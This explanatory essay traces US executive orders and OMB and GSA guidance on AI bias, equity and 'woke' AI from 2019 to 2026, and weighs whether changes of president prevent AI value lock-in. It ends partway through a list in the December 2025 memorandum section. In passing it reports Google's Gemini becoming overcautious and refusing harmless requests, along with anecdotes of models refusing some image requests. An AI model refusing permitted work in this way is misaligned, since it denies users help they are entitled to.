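# US presidential directives on AI ideology, and whether changes of president prevent value lock-in

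## How a president can influence AI models, and what lock-in means

In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), which named discrimination and bias among the harms of irresponsible AI and gave federal agencies duties on equity and civil rights. In July 2025, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), which told the same agencies to buy only language models that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

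The products at issue are large language models (LLMs), AI systems that companies train on large amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all run on such models, and both the public and federal employees use them. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that in August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, put all three on a purchasing schedule open to federal, state and local bodies. An LLM's answer about history, race or an election can favour one side of a dispute, and both presidents wanted to influence how that happens. But companies build the models, and the law gives a president only limited means of directing those companies.

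### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives a general power to issue them (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). A valid order still has the force of law. To be valid, it must rest on either the president's own powers under Article II or a power that Congress has delegated.

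Courts usually test whether a president has the power to act by using a framework from the steel seizure case of 1952. President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled the order unconstitutional. Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion, which later courts adopted, reasoning that a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's authorisation, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will.

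Two later rulings that Richards cites limit the tools a president might use on AI. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down an order by President Trump that denied federal grants to "sanctuary" cities and counties, which limit their help with immigration enforcement. The court reasoned that Congress controls spending and had not let the president add his own conditions. In 1996 another appeals court threw out an order that barred the government from contracting with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers. So a president has wide but not unlimited room to set terms for federal purchases.

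A president cannot command a private company to train its public model in a certain way without a statute authorizing it, and courts could still consider whether the command violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. In Executive Order 14319, President Trump wrote that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", and he limited the order to the models that agencies buy.

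An order stays in force after its author leaves office, until a court strikes it down, Congress overrides it (if the president was using a power that Congress had delegated) or a president revokes it. A new president can revoke it by issuing another order, without a vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) illustrates this with a rule on notices to workers. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. President Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, President George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and President Obama revoked it again in 2009. President Trump likewise revoked Executive Order 14110 in 2025.

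Presidential orders are also not always carried out. President Obama ordered the closure of the Guantánamo Bay detention facility in his first week in office, but the Congressional Research Service reported that it was still open fifteen years later.

### From an order to a contract clause

A president's directive creates obligations for a company through several documents, each with a different author. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler (2025) calls the documents that turn broad principles into procedures "intermediate instruments". The most important are the memoranda that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues to guide agencies.

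In Executive Order 14319, President Trump set out two requirements for AI models, called the Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Trump gave OMB 120 days to explain to agencies how to apply both principles.

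OMB took three weeks longer than that, publishing its memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December 2025. From that date agencies had to include terms on the two principles in every new request for an LLM, and they had until 11 March 2026 to rewrite their purchasing policies. They were to change existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. OMB also told agencies to make the terms a condition of payment, so that they could end the contract of a vendor who refused to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. Under a sunset clause, the memorandum ends in December 2027, more than a year before the presidential term does, unless someone renews it.

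Next, an agency turns the guidance into contract language. GSA did so through a class deviation, a change to an agency's buying rules that applies without waiting for formal rulemaking. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause is effectively policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it a formal regulation after public comment. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and GSA's contracting officers now write it into contracts for systems in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data.

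GSA's contract clause is weaker than President Trump's order, which was to "procure only those LLMs developed in accordance with" the two principles. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause requires a contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. A vendor can also meet its obligations on paper without altering a model. President Trump had himself instructed OMB to let vendors satisfy the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the model's instructions or test results, and Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves. A president's directive, a contract's requirements and a model's behaviour can therefore differ, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

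### Four channels of influence

Executive Order 14319 works through conditions on purchases. In principle, this is the most direct way to influence a model, because a contract can specify how the product should answer. But the conditions cover only the product that the government buys. A developer can give federal customers a version with its own settings and leave the public one unchanged, or it can decide that one model for everybody is cheaper, in which case the government's terms affect all users. Many agencies also buy from resellers and integrators rather than from the developer, and OMB concedes that what these firms can disclose or change depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns contractors that they remain responsible under GSA's clause even for models they do not control.

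A president can also set rules for how agencies use the AI they have acquired. OMB issued such rules under President Biden in March 2024 and replaced them under President Trump in April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which still commits agencies to "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". These rules determine whether an office may rely on a model for a given task and what checks it must run first, which matters a good deal to someone whose benefit claim passes through the system. They don't change the model itself unless developers adapt it to win government business.

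Federal standards and funding work more slowly. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024) summarise Executive Order 14110 as requiring agencies to establish safety and testing standards and large developers to share their safety tests with the government. Standards change what developers measure, and a company that must report a score has a reason to train for it. A standard can also become binding later, when a contract refers to it. GSA's clause, for instance, takes its list of AI development tasks from a risk framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Research grants could have a similar effect, but under the ruling on sanctuary cities, the president needs Congress to authorise any new condition.

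The remaining channel is informal pressure, such as public attacks, hints of an investigation, private requests and threats of lost business. Early in 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, the administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls this a "very public breakup" and notes that GSA's first draft of its AI clause followed it. Informal pressure may change a model more than any contract, because a worried company can change its product for everyone without saying why. It is also the hardest channel to trace, since the company need not explain the change, and it leaves the next president with no document to revoke.

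### Where a model's values come from

How much any of these channels can achieve depends on where the tendencies in a model's answers arise. Developers shape them at several points.

A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and the model learns the attitudes in that writing along with the facts and grammar. The sources and their proportions therefore affect what attitudes the model learns, even when nobody is thinking about politics. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers and what it favours or refuses. Typically, people or other AI models compare answers to the same question, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Much of what users notice about how a model handles disputed subjects, such as whether it offers an opinion or lays out several views, comes from this stage.

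Developers often guide post-training with a written specification of the behaviour they want, such as the "Model Spec" that OpenAI publishes or Anthropic's published "constitution". After training, the developer or a customer can add a system prompt, a set of plain-language instructions placed before every conversation. The model processes these instructions together with the user's question. Anyone with access to the system prompt can rewrite it in minutes, without retraining the model.

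| Source of values | Who decides | What a federal buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer | Ask about steps that affect accuracy, and about any training done abroad |
| Post-training | The developer, sometimes a reseller that trains the model further | Ask for the results and methods of bias tests |
| Written specification | The developer | Ask to see it, and buy elsewhere if it is unacceptable |
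| System prompt | The developer, then the reseller or the agency | Ask to see it, and add instructions where the product allows |

The right-hand column follows OMB's list of what agencies may request, and is mostly questions. OMB advises agencies not to demand a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour. GSA went further in a June 2026 draft, quoted in Venable (2026), which would have forbidden contractors to embed partisan judgments through "training data selection, fine-tuning" or system prompts, among other methods. GSA dropped that prohibition from the final clause but kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use.

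A buyer has the most control over the system prompt, which is also the easiest part to change back. The developer controls the training that affects every user, and a president can influence that training only if the developer decides that cooperating is worthwhile.

### Lock-in and the two rival claims

Four terms describe how long a president's influence might last.

*Alternation* is the transfer of the presidency from one party to the other through elections, as when President Biden, a Democrat, handed over to President Trump, a Republican, in January 2025.

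*Entrenchment* means making a policy hard for later office-holders to change. If Congress writes an executive order's content into a statute, the next president cannot cancel it alone and needs votes in both chambers to repeal it.

A *critical juncture* is a short period in which choices have effects that are much harder to reverse later. One example is the summer of 1787, when delegates drafted the US Constitution in Philadelphia. They gave every state an equal vote in the Senate and specified that no state could lose it without its consent. That arrangement is still in place after more than two centuries of elections.

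*Lock-in* means that certain values or institutions stay in control for a very long time because no one can or will change them. Imperial China came fairly close. From 1313 until the court abolished the examinations in 1905, with some interruptions, candidates for the civil service had to master one school's reading of the Confucian classics, so each generation of officials learned to think like the last. People who worry about lock-in through AI imagine something more durable, in which AI systems with fixed values do much of the work of government and perhaps help build their own successors.

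On one view, changes of president protect against value lock-in. Each party overreaches in office, voters tire of it, and the next president revokes the worst of the last one's orders, as Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama each did with the union notices. Companies know that the presidency will change hands, which gives them a reason not to build their models around the current president's wishes. This can work even if no one is wise or neutral, as long as the parties keep alternating in power.

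The opposing view is that a new president can correct the values in AI systems only while those values can still be changed. If the values in widely used systems became very hard to alter, the ones in force at that moment would last, and the timing of elections would determine which values those were. In the summer of 2024 the standing instruction to federal agencies was Executive Order 14110, and by the summer of 2026 it was Executive Order 14319. Voters in 2020 and 2024 did not cast their ballots with a choice of lasting AI values in mind. On this view, regular changes of president make it a matter of chance which values last, but do not make them less permanent.

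Both sides can accept that changes of president prevent lock-in of ordinary policy. They disagree about whether AI will bring a critical juncture, and whether a president's directives would have influenced the models enough by then for it to matter which president had issued them.

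## 2019 to 2024: from trustworthy AI to equity and civil rights

In February 2019, President Trump signed the first executive order on AI, *Executive Order 13859*, which set up an "American AI Initiative" and dealt mainly with research budgets, federal data, computing power and worker training. Trump also told agencies to protect "civil liberties, privacy, and American values" when they applied AI, and repeated the phrase several times without defining American values. He gave OMB 180 days to write guidance for agencies that regulate private uses of AI. OMB published it in November 2020, more than a year late, and listed fairness and non-discrimination among ten principles that regulators should weigh.

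### The nine principles of 2020

On 3 December 2020, a month after losing the election, Trump signed a second AI order, *Executive Order 13960*. It set nine principles for federal agencies that design, develop, acquire or use AI. In 2025, Trump presented Executive Order 14319 as building on the 2020 order.

| Principle | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Lawful and respectful of the nation's values | Follow the Constitution and the law, including on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties |
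| Purposeful and performance-driven | Use AI where the benefits significantly outweigh the risks |
| Accurate, reliable and effective | Keep each use consistent with what the system's training prepared it for |
| Safe, secure and resilient | Protect systems against manipulation and attack |
| Understandable | Make operations and results clear enough for experts and users |
| Responsible and traceable | Assign human roles, and document design, inputs and outputs |
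| Regularly monitored | Test systems against the principles, and be able to switch off those that fail |
| Transparent | Give Congress and the public relevant information where practicable |
| Accountable | Enforce and audit safeguards, and train staff |

These principles concern how agencies use AI. The accuracy principle is a forerunner of the 2025 truth-seeking requirement, although in 2020 it meant little more than using a system for the kind of task it could do. None of the principles calls for ideological neutrality, unless one reads it into "our Nation's values", a phrase Trump again left undefined. The first principle mentions civil rights, but the words "bias" and "discrimination" appear nowhere in the order, and "equity" appears only as a legal term, in a standard closing disclaimer that the order gives nobody a right to sue.

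To put the principles into practice, Trump's order required each agency to list its AI uses every year, publish the list where it could, and draw up a plan to fix or retire any use that broke the principles. The order did not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, research, or AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. The last exception looked minor in 2020, but companies have since built LLMs into word processors.

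### The turn to equity

President Biden kept Executive Order 13960 in force and added to it. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper with no legal force. It listed five things people should be able to expect from automated systems: safety and effectiveness, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. To prevent discrimination, the office urged designers to assess equity before building a system, use representative data, and test for disparities between groups before and after release.

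In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had ordered by statute. The framework sorts an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, one of which is "fair – with harmful bias managed". NIST used "bias" broadly, to cover patterns in society and institutions, statistical errors such as unrepresentative samples, and habits of human thinking. It noted that all of these can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate.

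Neither document was binding, but Executive Order 14091, which Biden signed on 16 February 2023 as his second order on racial equity, did bind agencies. Trump had told agencies in 2020 to follow nine principles when designing, developing, acquiring and using AI. Biden told them to do those four things in a manner that advances equity, so far as the law allowed. He defined equity as the consistent, fair and impartial treatment of all individuals, including members of communities that have often been denied it. He defined algorithmic discrimination as unjustified different treatment *or impacts* that disfavour people because of race, sex, religion, age, disability or another protected trait, so a system can discriminate without anyone intending it to.

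### What Executive Order 14110 required, and of whom

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies, across eight policy areas. Equity and civil rights is one of the eight areas, alongside safety and security, innovation, workers, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad.

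In his statement of policy, Biden wrote that AI policies "must be consistent with my Administration's dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". He wrote that irresponsible use of AI in fields such as hiring, housing and healthcare had reproduced existing inequities and caused new kinds of discrimination. Section 7 of the order set out tasks to carry out this policy.

On criminal justice, Biden told the attorney general to help agencies enforce existing civil-rights laws in cases that involve AI, and to bring the heads of the federal civil-rights offices together within 90 days. He also gave the attorney general a year to report on AI in sentencing, parole, bail, police surveillance, crime forecasting, prison management and forensic analysis. Biden wanted the report to identify where AI could make law enforcement more efficient and accurate, and where agencies should limit its use.

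The Department of Health and Human Services had 180 days to publish a plan for states and localities that use automated systems to run its public benefit programmes. The plan had to cover notice to recipients, regular checks for unjust denials, and appeals to human reviewers. The Department of Agriculture had to give similar guidance to the officials who administer its benefits, and to tell them how to make sure that eligible people could get those benefits.

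The Department of Labor had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI in hiring. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had 180 days to explain how fair-housing and credit laws apply to online advertising and to tenant-screening software, which may rely on criminal, eviction and credit records. Biden only "encouraged" two financial regulators, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to consider requiring lenders to test their underwriting models and automated appraisals for bias. Harris and Jaikaran note that the order sets no deadlines for the independent regulators it encourages to act.

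Section 7 therefore imposed duties only on agencies. Those duties would affect a landlord, lender or employer only if officials then applied the law differently, and they might have no effect on a company that trained language models.

Section 4, on safety and security, placed direct duties on developers. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. He ordered the commerce secretary to require reports from companies working on "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The companies had to report their training activities and plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a system's flaws. Owners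 of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters too.

Until the commerce secretary set other conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Harris and Jaikaran cite researchers who estimated that no model had yet reached the general threshold, though OpenAI's GPT-4 came close. So at first the duty mostly applied to models that companies were still planning or training.

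### "Rights-impacting" AI

Biden left the rules for the government's own AI to OMB. Its director, Shalanda Young, issued them on 28 March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which set out checks for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI.

A use of AI is rights-impacting if the output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or organisation, and if that decision has a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on one of three things:

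- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy, including freedom of speech and protection from discrimination;
- equal opportunities, for example in education, housing, credit and employment;
- access to critical government resources or services, such as healthcare and public housing.

Young added a list of uses that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting, including immigration risk assessments, tenant screening, hiring and firing decisions, credit scoring, and attempts to detect emotion or deception. An agency's chief AI officer could overturn the presumption for a particular system only by documenting a risk assessment and reporting to OMB.

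Suppose an agency wants to use a model to flag benefit claims as possible fraud, one of the uses on the list. It would first have to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, risks and data quality, test the model in realistic conditions, and have the results reviewed by people who had no part in building it. Because the use affects rights, the agency would also have to check whether the model performed worse for some demographic groups, and whether a seemingly harmless variable such as an address was acting as a proxy for race. It would have to consult affected communities, or civil-society groups and experts where consulting the targets of an investigation makes no sense. After launch, it would have to keep monitoring for discrimination, tell claimants when the system contributed to a decision against them, and offer a human review where practicable. For most other rights-impacting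 uses, people could opt out in favor of a human alternative where practicable, but Young did not require this for systems that only detect fraud, since people committing fraud could opt out to avoid detection.

The agency had to mitigate any disparity it found that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that would "decrease equity". If it could not adequately mitigate a risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the system for decisions.

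Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to meet these requirements or stop using the AI, although OMB could extend the deadline by up to a year and chief AI officers could waive individual requirements. National security systems and the intelligence agencies were exempt. OMB rescinded the memorandum in April 2025, so its full set of checks bound agencies for about four months. But a 2020 statute requires agencies to file plans for complying with OMB's AI guidance every two years until 2036, whoever is president.

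M-24-10's provisions on buying AI were only recommendations. Young made some of them binding in a second memorandum, M-24-18, in September 2024. It used M-24-10's definition of rights-impacting AI and required agencies to write contracts that would get them the vendor information they needed for the checks. It applied to new requests for bids from 23 March 2025, two months after Biden left office, and OMB replaced it in early April.

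### Whether the order set rules for opinions

The text of Executive Order 14110 sets no rule about which opinions a model may express, though opponents came to describe the order as an attempt to impose an ideology on AI. The developers' reporting duties in section 4 concern security, and section 7 concerns decisions about people. Most of the other tasks that Harris and Jaikaran list under safety deal with matters such as weapons, critical infrastructure and the labelling of AI-generated content. A developer would not have breached any of these provisions if its chatbot gave strongly left-wing or right-wing answers about taxes or abortion.

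Similarly, the checks required by M-24-10 would not normally apply if a federal employee asked a chatbot to summarise the debate on affirmative action, however slanted the summary, because the employee would not be making a decision about a specific person. But the first item on Young's list of uses presumed to be rights-impacting is "blocking, removing, hiding, or limiting the reach of protected speech", so an agency that wanted to use AI to suppress political opinions would have faced the full set of checks.

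Critics can point to a passage in section 10, where Biden told OMB to make recommendations on testing generative AI and on safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs". The passage covers what a model produces even when no one bases a decision on it. Neither Biden nor Young defined "misleading" or "inflammatory", and people who disagree about immigration will disagree about which statements on it are inflammatory. An official with a political aim could have used those words to press a vendor about its model's answers. But Young only encouraged agencies to ask for testing, safeguards and test results in their contracts.

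Biden's order defined red-teaming as testing an AI system for flaws, such as "harmful or discriminatory outputs." Developers of the largest models had to report the results of relevant red-team tests once NIST had written guidance for those tests. A company could therefore have had to tell the government how often its model produced discriminatory text, but the order set no score that the model had to reach. Until NIST issued its guidance, the tests that companies had to report covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication.

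A better argument for the critics' description concerns the word "equity". Biden made advancing equity a goal of federal AI policy. Many conservatives reject that goal because they think it leads officials to seek equal results between groups instead of equal treatment of individuals. On that view, an agency that adjusts a model to reduce a lawful disparity is acting on a political belief. The order did commit agencies to a contested value, but it applied that value to decisions about loans, jobs and benefits, and hardly addressed the views that models express.

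### Gemini, the Republican platform and the defenders' reply

The dispute over opinions grew out of Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 began producing historically inaccurate pictures. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 got Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and requests for popes and the American Founding Fathers produced similar errors. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the next day that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

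Executive Order 14110 is a poor explanation for this. It did not require companies to diversify their pictures, and it was less than four months old. Young had not yet issued M-24-10, and NIST's guidance on testing was not due until July. The White House had some informal influence. In July 2023 Google and six other companies had made voluntary commitments to President Biden, including one to prioritise research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination. That may have encouraged work Google was already doing, but Raghavan gave a commercial reason for the tuning and mentioned no request from the government.

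Even so, Gemini gave critics an easily understood example, and Trump used it in Executive Order 14319 the following year. He had already promised at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 to cancel Biden's order on his first day in office and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech. In July 2024 the Republican convention adopted a platform that pledged to repeal the order because it said the order hindered innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The platform promised instead to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Its two objections are separate, since someone could oppose the order's reporting duties for developers without having any view on equity.

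Defenders replied that the order applied existing civil-rights law. They argued that a landlord who may not turn away tenants because of their race may not buy software that does it for him. In April 2023, before Biden signed the order, the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division jointly declared that their legal powers covered automated systems as well as other practices. Much of section 7 fits the defenders' description. Biden told the attorney general to support enforcement of "existing Federal laws", and told the housing department to explain statutes that Congress had passed decades earlier.

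The reply is strongest on hiring and housing. In 1991 Congress wrote into employment law that a practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects, even without intent, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act works in a similar way. The reply is weaker where Biden and Young went beyond the statutes. No general law requires an agency to mitigate a disparity merely because it decreases equity, or to consult underserved communities before using a model. Those duties came from the president, so a later president could cancel them without Congress. After Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a job applicant rejected by a biased screening program could still sue under the same statutes, although the agencies no longer had Biden's instruction to look for such cases.

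## 2025: the revocation and the order against "woke" AI

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office and 448 days after Biden signed it. The revocation is one line, item (ggg), of Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025). The same order also revoked orders on climate, Covid-19, immigration and federal ethics rules. Trump's later *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House) gives the total revoked as 78 orders and memoranda.

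Trump gave no AI-specific reason for the revocation. He opened the order by writing that DEI had corrupted American institutions, replacing "hard work, merit, and equality" with a preferential hierarchy. His other complaints were about borders, climate policy and inflation. He also revoked Biden's two orders on racial equity, one of which had defined algorithmic discrimination for federal agencies.

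Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out that revoking Biden's order did not undo what agencies had already done under it. For example, OMB's memoranda on using and buying AI stayed in force.

Three days after the revocation, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under 14110. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, and grant every available exemption in the meantime. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memoranda, and the advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan.

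Trump wrote in the opening section that the United States "must develop AI systems that are free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Neither his own AI orders of 2019 and 2020 nor Biden's had expressed that concern in those terms. He defined neither phrase, and the sentence had little legal effect, because reviewers were to compare Biden-era actions with the policy in section 2. That policy is to sustain American "global AI dominance" for human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Section 2 does not mention bias, so an official could drop a rule for slowing AI down but needed a further argument to drop one for promoting equity.

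### What the April memoranda kept and dropped

OMB issued both replacements on 3 April 2025, ten days late. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for the slow adoption of AI in government. OMB nevertheless kept most of Biden's rules.

The memorandum on using AI, M-25-21, merged Biden's "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one, "high-impact" AI. The test is still whether the output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. If an agency uses a model to flag benefit claims as possible fraud, and bases its decisions on the flags, OMB still requires the agency to test the model beforehand, write an impact assessment, have someone who did not help develop the system review that assessment, and monitor the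 results. People harmed by the decisions must still be able to get a human review and an appeal, when appropriate. If the agency does not do these things, it has to stop using the system.

OMB also tightened some details. An official must now sign the impact assessment to accept the risk, and an agency that waives a requirement must publish a summary of its reasons. Small, short pilot projects are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them.

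OMB narrowed the civil-rights provisions. The agency in the example no longer has to tell claimants that AI contributed to a decision against them. In other high-impact uses, people lost the option of a human instead of the machine where that was practicable. OMB removed election systems and a range of educational uses, such as cheating detection, from the list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. It also dropped the words "equity" and "bias" altogether.

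Under Biden, an agency had to correct disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that decreased equity. Under M-25-21, it must look for effects that may violate civil-rights laws and "implement appropriate mitigations". Friedler acknowledges that OMB may have simply removed repetition when it cut the memorandum from about 14,700 words to 9,700, but she concludes that it probably meant to weaken the protection. She helped write Biden's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and contributed to M-24-10, so she is not a neutral judge. Her reading fits Executive Order 14281, in which Trump wrote later that month that liability for unequal effects "violates our Constitution". He could not repeal the statutes that create such liability, but an agency that followed his view would find less unlawful discrimination to correct.

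Friedler nonetheless finds the continuity between the two memoranda more striking than the changes. She attributes it mainly to agencies' need for common instructions to carry out broad principles, whichever party is in power. Statute also explains some of it. In 2020 Congress required OMB to write guidance on federal AI, and in 2022 it told OMB to draw on the principles in Trump's Executive Order 13960. Personnel may have helped too, since Lynne Parker, a senior White House science official who spoke for the new memoranda, had worked on AI policy in Trump's first term and under Biden. Brookings likewise concludes that OMB chose to reinforce the existing system instead of dismantling it.

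Keeping the requirements on paper did not guarantee that agencies would follow them. Biden's checks had become binding in December 2024, whereas M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days to document that they had carried out the new ones. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst, told FedScoop that the core requirements had survived but that "it remains to be seen how faithfully this guidance will be implemented".

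The second memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), kept Biden's aims of competition among vendors and attention to risk, and required contracts to support the checks on high-impact AI. It also added a preference for American products and barred vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. According to Brookings, the rules covered requests for bids issued after 1 October 2025. Brookings also suggests such rules could spread to the private sector because vendors "rarely maintain separate standards" for public and private customers, though it offers no evidence for this.

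Neither the checks in M-25-21 nor the purchasing aims that Brookings describes involve testing a model's political opinions. An agency could meet both while its staff used a chatbot with a strong political slant.

### July: the Action Plan and three examples of bias

On 23 July 2025 the White House published the plan that Trump had ordered in January, *America's AI Action Plan*. It recommended that the government contract only with developers of leading language models who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework.

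In the framework's "govern" function, NIST advised organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity and inclusion when managing AI risks. Deleting that advice would change a company's legal duties only where a contract relies on NIST's text.

The same day Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which turned the plan's recommendation on contracts into an instruction. He opened with three examples of biased models, without naming any of them:

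- a model changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures, which describes Google's Gemini episode of February 2024;
- another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people, but complied when users asked the same for other races;
- a third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

These are anecdotes, and Trump gave no figures on how often models behave this way and no example from a federal office. The first two anecdotes involve pictures, but the order covers large language models, which it defines as models that generate "natural-language responses". An image generator falls outside that definition unless it is part of such a model, and Trump left OMB to say when agencies should apply the principles to other kinds of AI.

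The order also lists what DEI means in AI: the suppression or distortion of facts about race or sex, the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in outputs, and discrimination by race or sex. Many people who support diversity programmes would also object to distorted facts. The list then adds the "incorporation of concepts" such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model can incorporate a concept by assuming it is true or merely explaining it, and Trump did not distinguish the two. Psychologists have studied unconscious bias for decades and disagree about how much it affects behaviour, so a model would have to discuss the concept at length to describe the research accurately.

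This description appears in the order's statement of purpose. The definitions section covers "agency", "agency head", "LLM" and "national security system", but not "ideological dogma", "partisan" or "neutral".

### The two principles and the ways to satisfy them

The first of the Unbiased AI Principles, truth-seeking, applies when a user asks for factual information or analysis, which leaves room for fiction and role-play. It requires a model to prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and to acknowledge uncertainty. Every language model makes factual errors, and Trump set no acceptable error rate, though he told OMB to account for technical limitations.

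The second principle, ideological neutrality, has one sentence about models and one about developers. Models must be neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological ...". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the outputs. Much of a model's slant may come unintentionally from its training data or from the preferences of the people who rated its answers. Such a slant would not breach the rule for developers, however strong it was. It might breach the rule for models, depending on whether a model can "manipulate" an answer when nobody designed it to.

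The order then makes an exception for judgments that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A model may therefore write a speech in favour of a wealth tax if a user asks for one. The words "readily accessible" extend the exception beyond what users request. A company could build a model that answers from a progressive or a Catholic point of view, tell every user so, and argue that it had hidden nothing. It would still have to explain how its product was a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool, as the preceding sentence requires, and Trump did not say which sentence should prevail.

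Trump's instructions to OMB suggest that he was mainly concerned with hidden judgments. He wrote that the second principle requires vendors "to be transparent about ideological judgments", which they can do by disclosing documents. He also told OMB to "avoid over-prescription" and let vendors comply in different ways.

If a vendor breaks the contract and does not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor "decommissioning costs". Trump did not define these, but they would plausibly include removing the model from the agency's systems and moving staff and data to a replacement. The bill might be small for a chatbot that employees open in a browser, but it could exceed what the vendor earned if the agency has built the model into its case-handling software.

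Trump's stated hesitation to regulate models in the private market would not stop him or a successor from trying something stronger.

### December: OMB turns neutrality into paperwork

OMB carried out the order through memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. Its director, Russell Vought, repeated both principles almost word for word, cutting only "such as DEI" from Trump's phrase "ideological dogmas such as DEI". The memo also uses "woke" only where it cites the order's title, as Axios noted in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*. Axios thought the guidance read more like rules for high-risk contracts.

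Vought set two levels of disclosure. At the minimum level, an agency must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product;
- a model, system or data card, a summary document that typically covers training, known risks and test scores;
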